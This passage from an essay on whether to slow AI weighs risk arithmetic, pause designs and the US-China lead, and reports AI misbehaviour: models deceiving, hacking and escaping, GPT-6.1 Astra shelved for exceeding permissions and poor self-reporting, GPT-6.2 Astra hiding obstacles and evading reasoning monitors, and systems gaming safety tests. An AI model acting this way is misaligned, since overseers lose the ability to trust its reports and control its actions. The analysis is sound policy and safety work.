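The reply therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny, and Thorstad doubts both. People who think risk is high now usually blame new technology, and there will be more of it later. He finds little reason to expect humanity to become wise enough to control it, and notes that rich societies may still spend too little on safety because each country would prefer the others to pay.

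Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, which is the possibility that matters most for a decision about slowing AI. An aligned superintelligence might detect new diseases, enforce treaties and stop misaligned rivals. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of another of his papers explains that he also doubts AI will improve itself rapidly enough to transform the world. If he is right, there is less reason to hope for an early end to the dangerous period, and also less reason to fear a sudden takeover.

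Critics also object to assuming one fixed extinction risk when nobody knows the true risk. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, wants to give some real probability to a future with almost no risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk will settle at one in a million per century. That possibility alone adds about 10,000 centuries to the expected length of the future, before allowing for the chance of extinction before the risk falls that low.

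A comment on Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* points out that survival would also be evidence of safety. If the risk per century were equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%, and humanity survived ten centuries, there would be about a 90% chance that the lower figure was right. But another participant warned against counting the benefits twice. Preventing extinction now achieves most if the present is dangerous and the future is safe, but if the future is safe mainly in cases where the present was never very dangerous, there was less risk to prevent.

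Thorstad's argument is a good reason to distrust Bostrom's figure of ten million years, but it does little to show that the future is worth only a few centuries. To conclude that, we would have to be nearly certain that humanity will never become much safer.

### If future people count for little

Many people don't accept the impersonal view. Barnett points out that even among moral philosophers, only a minority explicitly support longtermism. He also imagines a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone alive enjoys a century of utopia, then dies painlessly and is replaced by aliens. In the second, everyone alive spends two years in misery, then dies painfully and is replaced by new humans. He suspects that most people would choose the first. They probably would, but this shows only that people won't endure torment for the sake of their species, and they might still make a smaller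 sacrifice to preserve it.

Bostrom's estimates of the number of future lives are so large that giving each life a tiny weight would change little. Giving future people little weight overall therefore requires a limit on how much they count in total. Suppose losing all of them is g times as bad as the death of everyone now alive. If AI would prevent every death, about 0.75% of the people now alive would die because of a year's delay. The delay's harm and benefit would be equal if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.75/(1 + g) percentage points.

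One percentage point justifies a delay of 16 months if g is zero. It justifies 2 years and 8 months if future people count as much in total as everyone alive, and about 13 years if they count nine times as much.

For someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, removing a tenth of the risk would justify a delay of less than three weeks if g is zero, or about six months if g is nine. A 20-year halt would have to lower the risk by 15 percentage points if g is zero, or by 1.5 if g is nine. A 10% risk can't fall by 15 points, so someone who holds that estimate could support the halt only by giving future people some weight. Someone who puts the risk at 0.38% would have to reject the halt at either value of g.

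## Whether lesser harms would also justify slowing

Even someone who thinks AI very unlikely to cause extinction might want to slow it because of what it could do to jobs, security or democracy. Three questions help to decide whether such harms justify a general slowdown:

- Can people repair the damage afterwards?
- Would a rule aimed at that particular harm deal with it more cheaply?
- Would delay make the harm smaller, or only postpone it?

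Each question bears on the condition Δp × L > C. If people can repair the damage, L is smaller. If a less burdensome rule would remove most of the danger anyway, Δp for a general slowdown is small. If delay only postpones the harm, Δp is close to zero, while people still lose whatever benefits AI would have brought in the meantime.

Whether humanity can recover matters most when the harm is very large. Grey and Segerie call a disaster catastrophic, rather than existential, if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but humanity can recover, as Europe did after the Black Death killed a third of its people. The table shows the longest delay worth accepting to lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point.

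| Disaster | Counting only people alive today | Counting future lives fully |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 16 months | 10 million years |
| A permanent dictatorship makes life half as good | 8 months | 5 million years |
| A tenth of humanity dies, setting civilisation back a century | 7 weeks | 1 year |

As in the earlier calculations for extinction, the middle column assumes that AI would otherwise prevent every death, and the right-hand column assumes a future of a billion equally good years. The middle column also leaves out the suffering of those who survive the last disaster. "Half as good" is arbitrary, but the exact fraction matters much less than whether the dictatorship is permanent. If it fell after a thousand years, the figure in the right-hand column would drop from five million years to five.

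### Fraud, bias and lost jobs

Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Typical harms include car crashes, leaks of private data and unfair decisions about jobs and loans. A bank can return stolen money or reconsider a loan it wrongly refused. Some victims never recover, but society can find out what went wrong and change the rules. Laws against fraud and discrimination already exist, and regulators can require lenders to test their software. Slowing the development of new models would do much less, because criminals and careless lenders could keep using the old ones.

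Mass unemployment would be harder to deal with, though governments could replace lost wages by taxing the companies that profit from AI, and there would be more to share if AI made the economy much richer. Delay also might not save the jobs. In July 2026 the non-profit AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even under this plan, only 8% of Americans would do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

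Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's members still think slowing down would reduce the harm. They may be right, because a change that takes longer can do less damage even if the end result is the same. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. Suppose AI replaces half of all jobs. If this takes two years, retirement can account for only a tenth of the lost jobs, but if it takes ten years, retirement can account for half. (Young people would still find few openings.) Starting the same two-year change later would not let retirement account for more of the losses.

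Adoption may be slow enough without a slowdown in development. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, citing the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that in May 2026 US unemployment was below 5% and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. This is weak evidence of what would happen once AI could do nearly all intellectual work. If governments did need to slow adoption, they could tax or restrict automation directly, without delaying medical research.

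### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Slow adoption doesn't protect against criminals, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to change how it works. In the podcast interview that Axios quoted, Altman's reason for possibly pacing AI was to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. Time can reduce the harm from criminals, because once defenders have found and fixed a flaw in a program, attackers can't use it against anyone who has installed the fix.

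However, defenders can gain time without a general slowdown if a company lets them use a new model before releasing it to everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could help defenders do this. They doubt that stronger restrictions would gain them much more time, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones.

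Kapoor and Narayanan put more faith in resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. In the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. People responded with automated testing, better ways of distributing fixes and rewards for reporting flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers. Free programs have searched for flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the programs have become mainly tools for defence.

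This history is encouraging, but those programs only find flaws, whereas OpenAI's agents planned and carried out a break-in on their own in July 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. A few months' warning helps a software company much more than it helps a hospital with old equipment and nobody to update it.

Biological weapons could kill far more people, and nobody can undo those deaths. But an attacker who gets good instructions from an AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to intervene at these later stages, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and by asking trusted experts to look for gaps in safeguards by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures would also work against attackers who don't use AI.

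A general slowdown would sacrifice more of AI's benefits than such precautions would. If AI would otherwise prevent every death, a one-year delay would lead to as many expected deaths as a 7.5% chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, the break-even chance falls to 0.75%, and the case for delay is much stronger. In either case, holding back only the models that make weapons easier to build until the precautions are in place would delay fewer of those benefits. Holding models back matters most when they are open-weight, because a company can't recall a model after people have downloaded it.

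### Seizing power with AI

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders or let a government fall. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would remove this check. Nearly all power might then end up with one country, one company or even one person.

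Such a regime might be impossible to overthrow, which is why Grey and Segerie class permanent totalitarianism as an existential risk alongside extinction. Nobody knows whether it would last. Rulers would still die, and their heirs might fight each other. But if AIs did the policing and the fighting, citizens couldn't count on what ended earlier dictatorships.

Here a slower pace could reduce the danger directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that if growth keeps accelerating, a small lead becomes proportionally larger, even when everyone follows the same path. Suppose one country is three months ahead of another. If both economies double every year, the leader's is always 19% larger. But if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader's economy is 19% larger after one year, twice as large nine months later, and more than eight times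 as large within another three months. By then, the other country would be unable to resist the leader, even if it could have at the start.

A slowdown would do less to stop a president from replacing soldiers with loyal machines over 20 years, and narrower measures might help more. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* suggests checking whether somebody has trained an AI to serve their own interests, and improving security inside AI companies. Speed still matters, because the same article warns that very fast progress might leave people unable to understand what was happening in time to resist it.

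Even so, fear of dictatorship doesn't clearly favour a slowdown. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) treats rule by a few unelected people as a bad future even if everyone is well off, but suggests that the answer might be distributing AI more widely. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, but warned that many plans for a slowdown would themselves put AI in a few hands (signatories' remarks, copied by akrolsmir, 2026). To avoid this, the AI Futures Project proposes that several companies in several countries advance slowly together.

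### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control of their future without a coup or a rebellious AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour, so companies have to sell what people want and pay people to make it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would have much less reason to care what people want, even if every AI did exactly as its owner told it. States funded mainly by oil give some idea of the result, because they depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

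Gradual disempowerment is a "lesser harm" only in some of its forms. In the milder version, people remain rich but no longer decide anything important. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to extinction, for example through pollution or war.

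If people lost political power because AI had replaced their labor, it would be hard to win back. Strikes don't work if nobody needs the strikers, and a government with automated police can ignore protests.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest targeted rules that would require people to make critical decisions, limit what AIs may own, and tax AI revenue. But they expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. Companies would look for ways around them, and a country that kept people in charge might fall behind one that didn't, so the rules would need international agreement. A remedy for one problem could also worsen another. Benefits, for example, are only a partial answer to job loss. If the state supported everyone from taxes on AI, people would keep their incomes, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

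It is less clear that delay would help. Kulveit and colleagues think all this could happen without any sudden jump in AI's abilities, so slower progress might only draw the process out. More time would help if people used it to find a solution, and the researchers say nobody yet has a plausible plan. They propose work on faster and more representative democratic processes, and on AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. Still, what AIs are allowed to own and decide probably matters more here than how quickly they improve.

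*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. The criticism is fair, because people who lost their jobs to AI would keep their votes for some time and might well use them to stop that progress. But if their votes are what prevents disempowerment, the objection relies on a slowdown and is hardly an argument against one.

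### Slowing without the extinction argument

Some people want to slow AI for social reasons and don't mention extinction. *We Should Slow Down*, a blog post from August 2026, argues that very rapid change will strain already fragile social institutions, and that only governments can restrain companies under such pressure to justify their valuations. It also praises companies that release open-weight models, because a future with two gatekeepers to AI "seems dark". Supporting both a slowdown and open weights makes sense if the main dangers are upheaval and concentrated power, but it would be strange for someone who feared that a model anyone could download might kill everyone.

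Several signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" gave similar reasons. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation partly because of risks to labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment. Stephanie Chan of Google feared that AI would advance faster than states and societies could adapt. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI argued that the pace should be decided democratically, which requires companies to tell the public far more about what they are building. These reasons do not depend on the extinction argument, though none of the three signatories rejected it in these comments.

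Their best argument is about speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade unless people agree to slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this forecast. At that rate, a law that took five years to pass would arrive after 50 years' worth of change. This is also a problem for the three questions, because they apply to one harm at a time. A targeted rule may be the best answer to each of a dozen harms, but a legislature may not be able to write a dozen good rules in two years.

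Kapoor and Narayanan reply that drastic measures themselves threaten democracy, because they restrict people before any harm has occurred, place the burden on companies rather than on criminals, and often rely on emergency powers instead of legislation. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that if governments rely on keeping dangerous AI out of reach, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat the effort.

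They are right that resilience is useful whether or not anyone slows AI. But building it requires governments to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies. The US government is bad at this and has done little so far, as they admit. The extra time from slowing AI would help build resilience only if the government used it.

A slowdown may not give legislatures much more time. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who says that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". If legislatures can't keep up with AI now, they would still fall further behind during that slowdown, though more slowly than without it.

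## What extra time would do for alignment

The argument from extinction assumes that researchers would use a slowdown to learn how to align AI. Amodei used to doubt that they could. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have done much with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

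Today's models cheat, deceive people and break into computers, so researchers can observe these failures and test ways to prevent them. Amodei now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment.

### Whether an earlier delay would have helped

*AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. They worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments, and made little progress. The post concludes that alignment research may be unable to flourish while capability research is stopped.

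Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, disagrees. When Reed asked him in June 2026 when governments should step in to slow AI, he said now, or preferably earlier. One of his stories suggests that people could learn something from weak models. In about 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. The team then trained it to write poetry as well, and found that it readily wrote horrible racist poems. Its good behaviour in one kind of task had not carried over to another, which is close to what people now fear about superintelligence.

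Some of the necessary work does not need a powerful model. *We're not ready*, another post from 2023, favoured pausing AI at that time, partly because good information security could take years to build. Laws and treaties are slow too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If that is right, an earlier delay would have helped those institutions even if it was useless to people running experiments. Amodei's point about bacteria is persuasive for research on misbehaviour, but it doesn't cover everything that has to happen before superintelligence is safe.

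### What the time could buy

According to Irving, the leading companies have similar plans for controlling superintelligence. They train models to have a good character, use models to help supervise other models, and watch closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this might work. But all the evidence comes from models that are below human level in important respects, and he expects a major change when models surpass the people supervising them. The companies also train character in quite different ways. A slower pace would give researchers more time to find out which of these methods fail as models get stronger, before people's lives depend on them.

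More time could also improve interpretability, which means working out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it. Better interpretability could help catch models that behave well only during tests. Evaluators also need time to write harder tests as models become too capable for the existing ones. METR recently had to add tasks that take people far longer than those in its original set.

A company that pauses to work on safety gains little if someone steals its best model and continues developing it, and security is particularly slow to improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would protect a company against a determined attack by a powerful state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to level four.

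Irving wants much more theoretical work. He co-founded a non-profit, Resolution, to study mathematical models and small experiments that imitate the problems he expects when AI surpasses human level. He doesn't necessarily hope for a proof that an AI is safe, but learning that one training method can work and another faces a fundamental obstacle would already help companies know which methods to abandon. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project would use the time to make research more open. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he proposes that companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, so that outsiders can look for mistakes.

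Some approaches to alignment would take far longer than Amodei's year or two. The forum post *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research in which each step depends on the one before, so that hiring more people would not help. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make humans more intelligent first and have them solve alignment. Joseph Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects this to take more than a decade. Scientists would have to develop the enhancements and create the enhanced people, who would then have to do the research. Running copies of human brains on computers might eventually be quicker, but Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on that.

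### Holding back capability without stopping safety work

Carlsmith divides the task of developing AI safely into safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. Safety progress raises the level of capability that a developer can handle safely. The developer uses risk evaluation to determine where that level is and how close its newest models are to it. Capability restraint keeps the models below it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that knowing the next model is too dangerous is of very little practical use to a developer that cannot stop building it.

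They also explain why speed matters even if safety research depends on having advanced models. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models and use it in their work before a stronger one arrives, so they know less when it does.

Slowing AI development could still help alignment even if some safety research depends on stronger models. The danger depends on how much people understand when AI reaches a given level, whatever the date. Suppose half of the safety progress made before AI reaches a dangerous level would come from having time to think and experiment, and the other half from studying stronger models. If development ran at half speed, researchers would have twice as long. The first half of the progress would double and the second would stay the same, so they would have made 50% more progress by the time AI reached that level. If all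 of the progress depended on stronger models, the slowdown would gain nothing.

A slowdown would also do little for alignment if it stopped safety research. The most extreme proposals would shut down nearly all AI development, including much of the research the extra time is meant for. Carlsmith thinks any restraint should allow alignment research on real systems, and enough computing power for AIs to do some of it. That is hard to arrange because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept losing this research, since they have little hope for alignment research by unenhanced humans.

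Carlsmith would also rather have a check at each new level of capability, with a realistic way to pass it, than a single pause in which researchers solve the problem once and for all. He expects the first few years of delay to do more good than harm, because researchers would do the easiest work first, but he is less confident about decades. This is an informed guess, and nobody has measured how quickly delay would reduce the risk.

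### Two years at half speed

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, and that the best public models have reached up to 27 hours. The table shows what would happen over two years if the trend continued or if people slowed it down.

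| Pace | Doublings in two years | Time horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 6.7 | 2,700 hours (about 16 months of full-time work) |
| Half | 3.3 | 270 hours (7 weeks) |
| A quarter | 1.7 | 86 hours (2 weeks) |

At half speed, models would improve tenfold in two years rather than a hundredfold. They would still reach 2,700 hours, but after four years. In general, if a dangerous level is d years away at today's pace and people slow progress to a fraction v of that pace, they gain

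d × (1/v − 1)

years. Halving the pace therefore gains exactly as much time as was left. To get Amodei's extra year, people would have to start slowing a year before the critical level. If they started only three months before it, they would have to cut the pace to a fifth. A mild slowdown has to begin early, and a late one has to be close to a halt.

The trend looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The time horizons were less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace. A much bigger problem is that nobody knows which time horizon would be dangerous, or whether time horizons are the right thing to measure. An AI that can do a year's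 worth of programming may still be bad at running a company or deceiving an army.

Progress may also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is accelerating the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI is probably responsible for most of the difference. If so, halving the pace now would only return it to the pace of 2025.

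Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it. Still, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he did before, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress. If Cotra's extrapolation is right, a plan to gain a year by halving the pace would have to start almost immediately.

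### If AIs do the safety research

Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so Carlsmith puts much of his hope in AIs that do the research themselves. With such AIs, even a short pause could achieve a lot. Suppose a company assigns a tenth of its AI research labour to safety. If it stopped capability work for three months and moved all of that labour to safety, safety would get as much labour as in two and a half ordinary years. Some of it would be wasted, because experiments take time to run and new ideas often depend on earlier results.

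AIs may be better at the wrong kind of research. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

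Capability research is well suited to automation because a company can easily see whether a new model gets more problems right. So is some safety research. Irving thinks theory may be unusually easy to automate, since models can look for counterexamples and check proofs. But no computer can simply check whether an experiment shows that a model is honest. Without restraint, AI could speed up the development of dangerous systems more than it speeds up work to make them safe.

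People would also have to trust the AIs doing the work. A model that has learned to please its grader might produce safety research that is convincing but wrong, and the people reading it might have no better way to check. Carlsmith therefore thinks that learning how to make automated alignment researchers safe is especially important. A year spent on this would be worthwhile, because everything the AIs did afterwards would depend on it.

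### A short pause at the end

If safety research works best on powerful models, it might make sense to wait until the dangerous system exists and stop then. Bostrom explores this idea in a model with two phases. In the first, AGI does not yet exist, and researchers make moderate progress by studying weaker systems. The second begins when a company could deploy AGI but holds it back. Researchers can now study the AGI itself and get help from it, so they make very rapid progress for a few weeks or months and quite fast progress for about another year. By then they have solved the easy problems, so progress falls back to its earlier rate for several years and then becomes very slow.

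Under these assumptions, the best pause after AGI arrives usually lasts months or a few years. Bostrom finds that hurrying through the first phase can even be worthwhile, because it brings the productive part of the second phase sooner.

As a simplified example, suppose the risk from launching AGI is 50%, research before AGI lowers the remaining risk by 5% a year, and the first year of research on the finished system halves it. Delaying AGI by five years and then launching at once would bring the risk down to 39%. Pausing for one year between building AGI and launching it would bring the risk down to 25%, and an early delay would have to last more than 13 years to do as well. If AI would otherwise prevent every death, about 310 million people would die because of the five-year delay, against 62 million because of the late pause.

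Bostrom also models safety tests during the pause. In his model, a system with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test half the time, and one with a 10% chance fails one in ten. Such tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still help, because people can launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. But a misaligned system might recognise the tests and pass all of them.

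That is one reason to doubt that the late pause would work. Another is that the system might escape while people are studying it, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. In the example above, an 18% chance of losing control during the pause would cancel the late pause's advantage over the early delay.

The pause might also never happen. *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent*, a LessWrong post, recalls an earlier critique of plans to race ahead and slow down only when AGI is imminent. By then a company would be close to the largest prize in its industry, and it could afford to wait only as long as its lead over its rivals. Bostrom is more hopeful, and suggests that leaders may have more real choice over a pause at that point than over the date when AGI arrives. In the example, the five-year delay is safer if the chance of the late pause is below 45%. (This assumes that the early delay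 is certain to happen, which is just as doubtful.)

Irving would like governments to prepare for both. He says that in a last-minute pause, companies could move people and computers from capability work to safety work, and use safer methods that they would normally reject for being two to ten times slower. He thinks that fewer than ten people, mainly company heads and political leaders, could probably slow development if they agreed to. But in June he complained that no head of a leading company wanted to hear about slowing down alone.

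An early delay and a late pause together would lower the risk in the example to 19%. On the impersonal view, that reduction would easily justify the extra years.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

A small version of the late pause took place in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it kept to what it had permission to do and one of whether it reported its actions.

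In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The company's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), compares it with GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model. The two scored about the same on most alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, that had stopped it from doing its job. OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding product substantially reduced these omissions.

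OpenAI held back a finished model because of its own safety tests, despite intense commercial pressure. This is some evidence against the view that nobody would ever take a late pause. But OpenAI gave up little, since it had a replacement on sale within about two months and kept developing new models in the meantime. It would be much harder for a company to forgo superintelligence while a rival catches up than to forgo one release.

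The effect of the extra weeks on alignment is harder to judge. GPT-6.1 had problems with keeping within its permissions and with being open about its work. GPT-6.2 Astra seems better at the first, but not clearly better at the second. OpenAI also did not develop a version without the delay for comparison. According to the technical report that OpenAI published with the model, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. These results make even the unchanged scores difficult to interpret.

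## How a slowdown could fail or raise the risk

A slowdown helps only if it provides extra time and doesn't create a bigger danger. In her 2023 forum post *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose objected to a pause on both counts. She expected it to leave out important countries, where the dangerous work would continue, and to end in a sudden jump in capabilities. She thought a worldwide pause would need a global authority strong enough to become a permanent tyranny.

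### The jump when a pause ends

A pause could lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends, because of an overhang, which is unused computing power or know-how that builds up during the pause. Suppose governments forbid companies to train models bigger than today's, but manufacturers keep improving chips and researchers keep finding cheaper ways to train. When the ban ends, companies can use several years of improvements at once. Bostrom warns that this could be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have had no chance to get used to the models in between. In his most extreme case, the ban lasts until a dangerous model can run on a home computer, and then nobody can enforce it.

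The damage depends on how much of the missed progress companies can make up. Let d be the number of years until AI becomes dangerous at the normal pace, p the length of the pause, and c the share of the missed progress that companies recover as soon as it ends. The dangerous system then arrives after

d + p(1 − c)

years, and people get d − cp years of gradually improving models to learn from. Suppose d is four years and the pause lasts three. If companies recover nothing, the dangerous system arrives after seven years. If they recover half, it arrives after five and a half, but people get only two and a half years of gradual improvement instead of four. If they recover everything, it arrives after four years, exactly as it would have without the pause. People will have swapped three years of studying better and better models for three years of studying today's.

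But a pause can also slow progress in chips and research. If companies could not train bigger models, they would probably buy fewer chips, and manufacturers would have less money to improve them. Governments could also limit chip production directly, or raise the permitted size of models in small steps instead of removing the limit all at once. Belrose's critics complained that nobody was proposing to stop for a while and then drop every restriction. A short pause would also leave less progress to make up afterwards.

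These replies work, but they require wider monitoring. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips do not depend on a few huge data centres, so closing the data centres would not stop them. To prevent an overhang, a government would have to monitor chip factories and researchers as well, and the monitoring would have to expand the longer the pause lasted.

### Work that moves elsewhere

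A rule that binds only some developers may shift the work to others. Bostrom warns that during a pause, development could continue in secret, at less scrupulous companies, or in less cooperative states. He also worries about exemptions for national security. If civilian companies had to stop but the armed forces did not, researchers and chips might move into military programmes. Those programmes would put more effort into weapons, would be harder for the public to oversee, and might be worse at alignment.

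Rendall and colleagues describe a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse". When many developers each decide for themselves whether a system is safe, the least cautious one determines what happens to everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But very few of those projects could afford to train a frontier model today, so for now the problem mostly concerns a handful of companies in the United States and China.

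A careful country may do more good by slowing down than by trying to win, even if its rival races. Grace built a simple model in which two sides divide their effort between speed and safety. In one example, a misaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and safety work is half as useful to the other side as to the side that did it. The country's best choice in this example is to put everything into safety, which gives it no chance of winning but makes the rival's system much safer. Grace says her models are flawed, and the result depends on the rival using the safety research, but it shows that a rival's decision to race doesn't by itself make racing the best response.

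### How long the United States could slow alone

Most American opponents of a slowdown worry about China. The best Chinese models are open-weight, so outsiders can test them easily. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

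The gap is longer by other measures. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. But the gap can close quickly. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on a widely used index at its launch in October, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (both 53) and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (58).

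China is much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but it suggests that Chinese companies would struggle to train and run AI on the same scale.

Suppose the United States leads by L months, China keeps its present pace, and American companies slow to a fraction v of theirs. China catches up after

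L/(1 − v)

months. With a lead of three months, that is three months if American companies stop completely and six if they go at half speed. In both cases they gain three months of extra time before China draws level, because the lead is all they have to spend. Even the ten-month estimate falls short of the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

This calculation may be too pessimistic. The leading American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, so their true lead is probably longer. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a company can train its model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation, and can copy methods that others have shown to work. If Chinese companies rely heavily on American models and methods in this way, they would slow down when the Americans did.

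How far Chinese developers rely on distillation is disputed. American companies and agencies have accused them of it, and some people took two quiet months in Chinese AI as a sign that stronger defences were working. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) argues in reply that K3.1 Pro then improved on its predecessor despite those defences, and reports Moonshot's claim that the earlier model's gains came from its own design. This counts against the view that Chinese progress is all copying, though it doesn't show how fast Moonshot would advance if no other developer were ahead of it.

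Even if China caught up, the United States would not necessarily be defeated. China might draw level in a few months but then, with much less computing power, advance more slowly than American companies do now, especially if AI research comes to depend on running huge numbers of AIs. The safest conclusion is that the United States could slow down alone for some months, but probably not for years.

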